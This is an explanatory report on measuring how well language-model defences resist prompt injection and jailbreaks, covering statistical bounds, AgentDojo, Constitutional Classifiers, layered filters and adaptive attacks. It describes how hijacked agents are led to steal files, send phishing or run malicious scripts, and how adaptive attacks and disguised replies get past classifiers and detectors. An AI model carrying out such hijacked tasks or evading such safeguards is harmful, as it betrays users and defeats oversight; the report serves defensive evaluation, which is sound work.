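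Suppose the campaign would succeed against 90% of risky systems and 85% of acceptable ones. Five independent campaigns that all found nothing would cut the odds that the system is risky only 7.6-fold, less than one campaign of the better kind would. If both figures were 90%, no number of campaigns would change the odds. The success rate against risky systems is the same in all these examples, so that rate alone doesn't show how much can be learned from a failed attack. That depends on how differently the test turns out for risky and acceptable systems. For example, a team might count it as a success whenever the invented assistant adds a stranger's fact about penguins to a summary. Many assistants that would never give away a file might do that, so the result would be poor evidence about theft.

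These percentages are only illustrations, and the real ones are hard to measure. To estimate *q*₁, a team needs a positive control, which is a system known to have the weakness. The assistant's developer could build a copy with a deliberate hole in its filter, give it to several red teams, and record how many find the hole. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a system known to be acceptable, but an upper limit on *q*₀ is enough for a cautious answer. The control can also make the test look better than it is if the real target detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

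### Using near misses

When every attempt in a test fails, the result doesn't show how close each one came to success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to recover that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce, so researchers with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely a particular harmful reply was, even when the model refused. The paper calls this the query's "elicitation probability".

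Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and found that the highest scores rose in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to a large deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

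A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true rate behind a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten queries happened to score highest. The experiments used automated attackers that didn't adapt, and drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. Still, for a developer who can't run a million attempts, a rough forecast from near misses is more useful than knowing only that the test found no failures.

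### Attempts that resemble each other

The rule of three and Kaur's formula both assume independent attempts. If all 200 attempts in the invented plan for the email assistant fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the attack success rate. But a message that has failed 19 times will probably fail again, so the twentieth attempt adds little information. Ten messages sent 20 times each are less informative about attacks in general than 200 different messages.

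Published results show how strongly repeated attempts can resemble one another. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces figures showing that prompt injection succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, the success rate within 15 attempts would be 38%. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface, without safeguards, worked 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. In both tests, some targets were evidently much easier than others, and repetition did little against the hard ones.

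Survey statisticians correct for this with the "design effect". Suppose a test has *n* attempts in groups of *m*, and the correlation between attempts in the same group is *ρ*. The effective sample size is then:

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

If *ρ* is 0, attempts with the same message are no more alike than attempts with different ones, and all 200 count in full. If *ρ* is 1, each message either always works or never does, and the 200 attempts are worth only ten. Kaur points out that putting the effective sample size into the formula for a bound is only a first approximation. She prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each message has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. For 200 failed attempts with ten messages, the two methods give:

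| Correlation *ρ* | Effective attempts | Upper bound from effective attempts | Upper bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 69 | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 35 | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 26% |

The quick method is too pessimistic in the middle of the range, but by either method the simple bound of 1.5% is too low. A correlation of 0.25 is not extreme. Feng and colleagues, who used the same model to predict the effect of repeated jailbreak attempts, found that the parameters of the fitted beta distribution, α and β, were often below 1 and 2 respectively. The correlation between attempts on the same goal is 1/(α + β + 1), which is above 0.25 for such fits. The team can't estimate *ρ* from a clean test, because 200 identical results contain no variation to analyse, so it has to take *ρ* from earlier tests in which some attacks worked.

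Ordinary benchmarks have the same weakness. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looked at a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. That is like losing almost nine-tenths of the questions. He also splits the variance of an average score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the model's inconsistency on each question. Repeating questions reduces only the second part. In his example, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds. For a fixed budget, the team testing the assistant would learn more from writing new messages than from resending the old ones, provided the new ones aren't just rewordings.

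Reports often leave out the information a reader needs to make these corrections. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters most to users because responses are what they receive. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the unit of counting, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between them. For a red team that adapts, she counts a hundred messages from one expert, each written in response to the last reply, as one trial. Another trial would have to start afresh, with a different operator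 and no shared notes.

### From the attacks tried to the wider class

Even a large, varied and independent sample gives a bound only for attacks like those in the sample. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, made this point about an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the attack success rate. Willison said the result didn't guarantee protection against a more sophisticated attacker, and still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. Feffer and colleagues add that an exercise can't rule out harms that testers were never asked to look for.

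*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) makes a distinction that is useful here, although NIST developed it for questions with right answers. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two. The estimates may be almost equal, but generalized accuracy needs a wider uncertainty interval because a different selection of questions would have given a different result. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

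The bound that the developer of the invented assistant should report depends on which messages it is meant to cover. A bound of 1.5% is correct for the average success rate of those ten messages, even if some are stronger than others. The risk from malicious email involves the wider class of messages that a stranger might have written, so its bound has to allow for the small number of messages tested, and 4.5% is more reasonable if *ρ* is 0.25.

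To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, each model has an ability and each question a difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates its spread from the data. The researchers tried the approach on 22 models and three benchmarks. Where its assumptions hold, it gives narrower intervals than simple averaging. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two sets of reasoning tasks, the models averaged about 83%. On one set, about simple tables, they answered each question consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other,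 about logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question, and their scores varied less between questions. For a red team, the equivalent difference would be between a few messages that nearly always work and many that work occasionally.

Applying the model to attacks starts with a change of labels. The item becomes an attack, its difficulty becomes its strength, and the ability of the model becomes the system's resistance:

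log-odds of a successful attack = strength of the attack − resistance of the system

Feffer and colleagues fitted a mixed model to the 20,812 attacks in their study of red-team instructions, with random effects for the target model, the area of harm and the original set of instructions. A typical difference between target models changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.31, and a typical difference between areas of harm by 1.24. They used each starting prompt against five target models but included no term for individual prompts, so their intervals may be too narrow for conclusions about new prompts.

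A model for attacks needs more levels than NIST's simple case, since attempts belong to messages, messages to goals, and sometimes goals to a particular tester. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) handle this nesting in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Their method uses results from other groups to help estimate those with few results, and they designed it to work even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. They warn that "flat" models, which ignore the nesting, tend to produce overconfident conclusions. The analyst would also have to allow for the judge's errors, which matter less when a question has a known right answer.

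A deeper problem is that an attacker who can practise will pick the strongest message in a class, so the average over the class understates the risk. Averaging makes sense for benchmark questions because they don't change in response to the model. For attacks, the estimated spread of strengths is more useful, because it suggests how much stronger the best message may be than the typical one. If the attacker also learns from each reply, the analyst would have to model the learning or treat the whole campaign as a single observation.

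Finally, a mixed model can't estimate much from a result that is all zeros. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, ten of the 13 models tested never achieved the team's goal. The data therefore couldn't identify how much a change in conditions had altered those models' odds of success, and the estimates depended on the researchers' prior assumptions. The same would happen if the team analysed only the 200 failed attacks on the invented assistant. The team could instead send the same ten messages to several other assistants and fit one model to all the results. If attempts to steal the file succeeded 30% of the time on the others and never on this one, that would be good evidence that this assistant resists the messages better. If the attempts failed on every assistant, the messages may be weak.

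## Comparing a system with and without its defence

The most direct way to test a defence is to run the same attacks on the system with and without it. Everything else stays the same, including the model, its tools, the attacker's goals, the number of attempts and the judge. Testers also give both versions legitimate tasks, because a defence can stop attacks by blocking useful work too. For example, a filter that deleted all incoming mail would stop every attack by email, but the system could no longer handle legitimate messages.

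Keeping everything else the same is harder when another company runs the model. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of calls and got an older model, Opus 4.8, in 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only trace of the switch was the model name recorded with each call. A team that tests the undefended assistant one day and the defended one the next could mistake the effect of such a switch for an effect of the defence. It is safer to alternate between the defended and undefended assistants and log the model's name every time.

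A system's responses can vary between runs even when nothing about it has changed. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, reran the same 700 prompts with the random choice of words turned off, and 6.3% of the responses still changed. When a system is tested with and without its defence, a few attacks will therefore succeed in one run and fail in the other for reasons unrelated to the defence. Running the undefended version twice shows roughly how many.

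### The simulated workplaces of AgentDojo

For agent hijacking, researchers often run this experiment in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built and filled with dummy data. Each test case combines something a user wants with something an attacker wants. For example, the user asks how many appointments they have today, while text hidden in the data asks the agent to email a security code to a stranger. The first version used every combination within each workplace:

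| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker's tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The collection has since grown to more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), and CAISI has extended it for its own tests.

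The judge is ordinary code that checks the state of the workplace after the run, for instance whether the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injected instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. AgentDojo reports three scores:

- Benign utility: the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack: the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.
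- Targeted attack success rate: the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

An agent can have a low attack success rate because it is bad at its job. In the original tests, attacks succeeded against Command R+ in only 0.95% of cases, but the model completed just 25% of user tasks when there was no attack. For GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 48% and the task completion rate was 69%. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, also warn that weaker agents may fail at the attacker's task for the same reason they fail at the user's. Testing utility adds little to the cost. On GPT-4o, the 97 user tasks without attacks cost $4 to run, compared with about $35 for all 629 attacks.

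The legitimate tasks also need to be varied enough to show the harm a defence can do. *StepGuard* (2026) tests its guard model on AgentDojo and on a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, in which some third-party instructions are helpful. A defence that deleted every instruction in incoming data would do badly on AgentDyn, and it would also fail a user who wants the assistant to follow the directions in a colleague's email.

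For jailbreaks, comparable tools include HarmBench, a framework for automated red teaming, and StrongREJECT, whose grader scores replies against a rubric. Vassilev and colleagues list both among the public benchmarks of how easily models can be jailbroken. To measure how much a jailbreak defence impairs ordinary use, a team also needs harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the StrongREJECT grader and took 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, which is designed to detect excessive refusals.

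### Absolute and relative reductions

Suppose the developer of the invented email assistant runs 400 different attacks with its filter off and then on:

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 160 of 400 | 24 of 400 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 6% |
| 95% interval | About 35% to 45% | About 4% to 9% |

The developer can describe the improvement in two ways:

absolute reduction = 40% − 6% = 34 percentage points

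relative reduction = 34 / 40 = 85%

If a filter cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 6%, 34 fewer attacks in every 100 succeed, which is 85% of those that would have worked. A filter that cuts the rate from 0.4% to 0.06% also stops 85% of the attacks that would have worked, but that is only about one in every 300 attempted. Readers need the success rates with and without the filter to tell these cases apart.

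The intervals in the table assume that the 400 attacks are independent, and they do not account for each attack having run against both versions. A paired analysis does, by counting the attacks whose outcome changed. Suppose all 24 attacks that beat the filter had also worked without it. Then 136 outcomes changed, all from success to failure, and the 95% interval for the absolute reduction is about 29 to 39 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives almost the same interval because the effect is large.

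Pairing helps much more in a close comparison. Suppose the developer revises the filter, and 14 of the same 400 attacks now succeed instead of 24. If the filters had been tested on separate samples of attacks, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about one time in ten. But suppose 13 attacks got past both filters, 11 got past only the old one and one got past only the new one. McNemar's test uses just the 12 attacks that got past one filter but not the other. If the filters were equally good, each of these attacks would be equally likely to get past either one, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would happen only about 0.6% of the time.

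Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a defence that queries the model with several slightly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. The defence lowered the attack success rate from 74% to 65%, and the 95% intervals overlapped slightly. When they paired the attempts by harmful request and by run, 43 had succeeded only without the defence and 15 only with it. If the defence had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. Those 15 successes don't necessarily mean that the defence helped the attacker, because the search for a working prompt is partly random.

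### What the defence costs

A defence can block harmless material, make the system worse at its work, slow it down and use more computing power. The developer of the invented assistant could measure these costs as follows:

| Cost | Measurement | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Share of 10,000 harmless emails blocked | 0 | 0.2% |
| Lost utility | Share of 200 legitimate tasks completed | 90% | 87% |
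| Delay | Median time per task | 8.0 seconds | 8.6 seconds |
| Computing | Average cost per task | 2.0 cents | 2.3 cents |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, a filter blocks 2,000 of every million harmless emails by mistake. If the same mail also includes 100 malicious messages and the filter catches 85 of them, it raises 2,085 alarms, and 96% of them are false. People who review the alarms will soon learn to ignore them.

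The number of false alarms doesn't determine how much utility is lost, because one blocked invoice can ruin a task while the user may never miss a blocked newsletter. Debenedetti and colleagues found that several of their defences even improved utility when there was no attack, presumably because these defences emphasised the user's original instructions more.

The harmless test material should resemble what the system will receive in use. Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted several filters to block 1% of one collection of ordinary instructions, and the filters then blocked different shares of other harmless collections. A developer who uses office email to set a filter's threshold may get many more false alarms when the filter is used in a hospital.

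### When neither defence is better

Vassilev and colleagues advise researchers to measure robustness (worst-case performance) and accuracy (average-case performance) together, and to plot competing defences on a chart with one on each axis. A defence is a bad choice if another beats it on one axis without being worse on the other. The remaining defences form the "Pareto front". Each has some advantage over every other, so the chart doesn't rank them. NIST's rule for comparing measurement trees can also fail to produce a ranking.

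Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, supply figures for such a chart. PromptArmor gives an ordinary language model the data an agent is about to read and asks it to find any injected instructions. Software then deletes those passages, and the agent carries on with the user's task. The researchers protected an agent based on GPT-4.1 in AgentDojo and tried several models as the guard, along with older defences:

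| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.53% | 64.27% | – |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.00% | 72.02% | 0.56% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.08% | 76.35% | 0.34% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 6.84% | 51.35% | 11.24% |
| Repeating the user's request | 29.89% | 76.39% | – |
| Tool filter | 0.79% | 18.80% | – |

Of the two best versions of PromptArmor, GPT-4.1 stopped slightly more attacks and o4-mini let the agent finish more work, so neither is better overall. Repeating the user's request after each tool call is also technically on the Pareto front, because its utility is 0.04 points higher than o4-mini's. That difference could easily be chance, and even if it is real, it is too small to justify an attack success rate 30 points higher.

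The tool filter is worse than o4-mini on both measures. It makes the agent choose the tools it needs before reading any untrusted data, so an agent that only has to summarise mail can't send any. Debenedetti and colleagues had found it quite effective with GPT-4o, where attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time and utility under attack was 56%. With GPT-4.1, utility was only 19%, so results for a defence on one model may not hold for another. The filter also can't rule out the attack in 17% of AgentDojo's original cases, because the tools that the user's task requires are enough to carry it out.

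PromptArmor made the agent more useful under attack than it was with no defence, because deleting an injected instruction lets the agent return to its task. But the weakest guard model, GPT-3.5, left the agent less useful than no defence did. GPT-3.5's detection also depended heavily on its instructions. When they didn't define "prompt injection", it missed 60% of the contaminated data and 34.5% of attacks succeeded. Adding the definition cut the misses to 16% but raised false alarms from 0.06% to 11.24%.

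The best results are impressive but have limitations. The attack success rate counts a goal as achieved if any of four kinds of attack worked, while utility is an average over the four, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. A rate of zero over 629 independent cases would put an upper bound of about 0.5% on the true rate, but these cases aren't independent because they reuse the same few attack goals. The false-alarm rate of 0.56% applies to each piece of data the agent reads, so a task that needs ten pieces has a 5.5% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Shi and colleagues didn't measure the delay, the extra computing the defence needs, or the agent's utility when nobody is attacking, which is the normal situation for most users.

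### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured more of a defence's drawbacks in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden requests in a field. They wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model generate training examples from it. They used these examples to train two classifiers. One screens what the user types, and the other monitors the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off.

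Their first prototype resisted a large public bug bounty, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. They then trained a more practical version on a constitution about chemical weapons and compared the same model with and without it:

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | Under 5% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points more |
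| Computing | Baseline | 23.7% more |

The attack set included 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, so the classifiers hadn't memorised them. However, the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms, which may make the result look slightly better than it should. The increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, or 2,000 to 6,000 refusals per million conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, so chemistry students would notice the classifiers more than most users.

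Attacks on the unguarded model succeeded so often partly because the researchers had removed attempts that failed even on a model without safety training. In a separate test of the prototype, they replayed a sample of prompts from the bug bounty, and 14% succeeded with safety training alone, compared with 0.5% with both classifiers. The success rate fell by a similar proportion in both tests, at least 94% in the first and 96% in the second, but it fell by more than 81 percentage points in the first and 13.5 in the second. Participants in the bounty had often reworded the questions to get past the classifiers, which made many of the prompts less harmful. So attacks collected against one defence can give a misleading baseline for a system without it.

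*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation of these classifiers. Attackers had found ways to disguise a reply so that it looked innocent to a classifier that received it without the request, so an "exchange classifier" reads the two together. To save money, later versions screen all traffic with a first stage that uses little compute and pass only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. In the final version, the first stage is a "probe", a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

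Paid red teamers attacked each system. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got the system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Computing relative to previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
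| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest gain is the saving in computing. If the previous generation added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, as in the 2025 study, the final version would add less than 1%. The evidence on refusals is more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the previous-generation system in their own comparison had a rate of only 0.073%, and two of the newer systems refused less than the final one.

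The evidence that the final version is more robust is weaker than it looks from the rates. Given 14 vulnerabilities in total and the number of attempts on each version, the red teamers would have found at most one in the final version about 15% of the time even if it were no stronger than the previous generation. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the bounty's questions and payments changed between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model matters little, because the classifiers provide most of the protection. Even so, this comparison is less controlled than running the same attacks with and without the defence.

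### Testing several layers

Developers often stack defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses. To measure what each of two filters adds, a team can run the same attacks on versions of the system with neither filter, with each alone, and with both. Sharma and colleagues tested three of these versions when they replayed the bounty prompts. The attack success rate was 14% with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with the output classifier as well. The drop from 2% to 0.5% shows what the output classifier adds to the input classifier, but not how well it would work alone.

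Teams sometimes skip the combined test and multiply the separate success rates. Suppose the invented assistant has a second filter, which alone lets 40 of the 400 attacks succeed, or 10%. Multiplying 6% by 10% gives 0.6%. This is wrong even if the filters fail independently, because both rates already include the 240 attacks that fail without any filter. Of the 160 that work on the undefended assistant, the first filter misses 24 (15%) and the second misses 40 (25%). With independent failures, the expected result is:

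160 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 6 attacks, or 1.5% of 400

If the second filter misses everything the first one misses, all 24 attacks get through and the rate stays at 6%. If no attack beats both filters, the rate falls to zero. Testing the filters separately can't show which of these is true.

For two filters that see the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of attacks that each filter misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses:

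share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Multiplying the miss rates is correct only when *ρ* is zero. Yang measured how far real filters depart from this, using 560 actions that an agent should not be allowed to take. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions. Multiplication predicts that both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. When one of the models was paired with a set of fixed rules that missed 13.4% on its own, the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that multiplication predicts.

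A layer's own score is therefore a poor guide to what it adds. In Yang's study, an extra pack of rules cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but stopped nothing that combinations of three model judges had let through. The results also depended on whether referring an action to a human counted as catching it. One model referred 47 of the 560 actions, and five conclusions reversed depending on how such referrals were counted. The good result for the rules may not hold elsewhere, since their developers had tuned them on some of the test material. On an outside collection they missed 53%, even though no attacker was trying to evade them.

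Combining different kinds of defence seems sensible. Cunningham and colleagues found that pairing their probe with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two separate classifiers, and that the probe and classifier agreed less about which exchanges were harmful. Filters that work differently can still fail together, though, when some attacks are harder for all of them to stop. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven defences and found that the difficulty of obtaining each harmful answer explained most of the correlation between the defences' failures.

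False alarms also accumulate. Seven independent filters that each block 1% of harmless requests would together block 6.8%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined their seven defences, the stack refused 83% of the harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from measuring each defence separately. The stack also let through more attacks than predicted wherever they had enough data to tell. Layers run in sequence, and one that alters a prompt changes what the next one receives, so a team has to test the stack in the order it will run.

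### Attacks outside the set

A with-and-without test also covers only attacks like those in its test set. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a computed string of characters, but none of the 100 written in fluent sentences. A test with only the first kind of prompt would have given the filter a perfect score.

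Holding back some attacks for testing helps only if they differ enough from the rest. Zhu and Yang built a defence for AgentDojo that learns from records of earlier attacks, and it reduced the success rate of their strongest attack to zero on held-out cases. No combination of user task and attacker's task appeared in both the records and the test cases, but the individual tasks could appear in both. AgentDojo's Slack suite, for example, has only five attacker's tasks, so the records almost certainly included each of them in another combination.

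Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence against any specific attack, so they designed AgentDojo to let researchers add new attacks. Vassilev and colleagues want people who propose a defence to try to break it. That takes time, but many defences that looked strong have failed once attackers adapted to them. A fixed set of attacks is still a sensible first test, because it takes little effort to run and can rule out a filter that fails against last year's attacks before an expert spends time on it.

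## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Most of the tests described so far used static attacks, which testers choose in advance and don't change in response to the defence. Real attackers act after the developer has built the defence, so they can study it and change their messages based on how the system responds. Adaptive attacks, which testers design or adjust to beat a particular defence, are therefore more realistic.

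The two kinds of test can give very different results. With the invented email assistant's filter on, 24 of 400 different attacks (6%) succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who practises on a private copy of the assistant will need about 17 tries on average to find a message that works. If that message works reliably, they can send it to a thousand other users and succeed with almost all of them.

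A static test also overstates how well a defence works if the developer built the defence with the same attacks in mind. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) gives an example from an open-source project to detect prompt injection. One of the project's detectors looks for changes of writing style within a document. It made no mistakes on a set of attacks that Munirathinam had generated for the paper. It was then tested on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased attacks, and caught none of them. Nobody had adapted to the detector, but the new documents didn't resemble the old ones.

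### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers had already learned this lesson with programs that label images, which an attacker can fool by altering a picture slightly. Many researchers proposed defences, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke those published at leading conferences. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images, and researchers were still breaking new defences in 2020. Training a program on a fixed collection of altered images also failed. Generating new attacks against the program throughout its training helped, but only against the kinds of attack used.

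This history supports NIST's advice to attack one's own defence. Munirathinam did so with another of the project's detectors, which compares incoming text with known attacks and has a table of words that count as similar. The detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none when the attacker took the table into account. The test was small, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to replaying old collections of prompts. Nasr and colleagues think that adaptive testing of these models' defences is now worse than it was for image classifiers a decade ago. One reason is that good attacks on language models are harder to automate. An algorithm that needed little computation could break most image defences better than any person could, but in 2025 expert humans were still routinely better than algorithms at attacking language models.

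### CAISI's attacks on an agent

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, shows how much an adaptive test can change a result. The target was an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted hijacking in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. That version also resisted known attacks much better than the previous one.

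Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model. They used a random selection of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace suite to develop the attacks, then tested them on held-out user tasks. The strongest older attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

Holding out user tasks suits this threat model because an attacker who plants an email knows what they want the agent to do, but usually not what the user will ask it to do. If the team had tested the attacks on the same tasks it had practised with, some of the 81% might have come from attacks that work only for particular requests, such as a question about Tuesday's appointments. The team wrote the new attacks for Workspace, but they also succeeded in AgentDojo's other three environments. CAISI takes this as a sign that real attackers may succeed without detailed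 information about their target environment.

The study doesn't show whether the upgraded model was safer than its predecessor, because CAISI compared the two versions using attacks that existed before the upgrade. To compare them fairly, the red team would have to put as much work into attacking the older version as it did the newer one.

CAISI also spent several days improving AgentDojo. It fixed faults in the existing scenarios and added attacker tasks in three areas the original benchmark had not covered: running a program from an untrusted address on the user's computer, stealing data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to the people the user was due to meet. The agent often carried out these tasks in all three areas.

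### Five tasks behind one average

For five of the attacker's tasks, CAISI reports an average success rate of 57% on a single attempt. When it tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

About a fifth of the cases withstood all 25 attempts. If all the attacks had been equally likely to succeed and the attempts were independent, practically every case would have produced at least one success. The chance of success per attempt in the cases that withstood every attempt was probably low, with a 95% upper bound of about 11% in any one case. If the attacks never worked in those cases, they must have worked on about 71% of attempts in the other four-fifths to give the overall average of 57%. The agent was therefore very easy to hijack in most cases and quite hard to hijack in the rest. CAISI repeated the attacks without changing them, so an attacker who rewrote the message after each failure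 might have got through in some of the hard cases too.

The tasks also differ greatly in how much harm they do. The mildest was sending an innocuous email to a stranger. The worst was emailing the user's five largest files to the attacker, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand. CAISI found that running a malicious script had a high success rate and serious consequences, because it makes other attacks possible. Stealing the files seldom worked, but CAISI still wants developers to take it seriously.

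With invented figures that fit this description and have the same average, the five tasks might look like this:

| Attacker's task | Success rate | Harm per success | Expected harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a harmless email | 95% | $1 | $1 |
| Run a malicious script | 90% | $2,000 | $1,800 |
| Forward a login code | 60% | $500 | $300 |
| Send phishing emails to the day's contacts | 30% | $1,000 | $300 |
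| Steal files and demand a ransom | 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Average | 57% | | $680 |

A defence that stopped only the harmless emails would cut the average success rate from 57% to 38% but leave the expected harm at $680. One that stopped only the ransom attack would cut the average only to 55%, but would reduce the expected harm to $480. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore choose the first defence, even though the second prevents more harm.

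### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

CAISI attacked a single model. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 defences. The papers introducing those defences had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most.

All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidates, scores how well each one works, selects the best and uses them to produce the next batch. The study used four versions of this loop:

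- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help. Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable and tried them on only one defence. A well-known attack of this kind makes 256,000 queries to produce a string of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words).
- In reinforcement learning, a model writes the attacks, and further training rewards it for the ones that work.
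- In search, a model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, guided by comments and scores from a second model.
- In human red teaming, more than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it dealt with their text.

The defences also fall into four groups:

| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
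|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the model's input | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Repeating the user's request | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
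| Relies on a secret that the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

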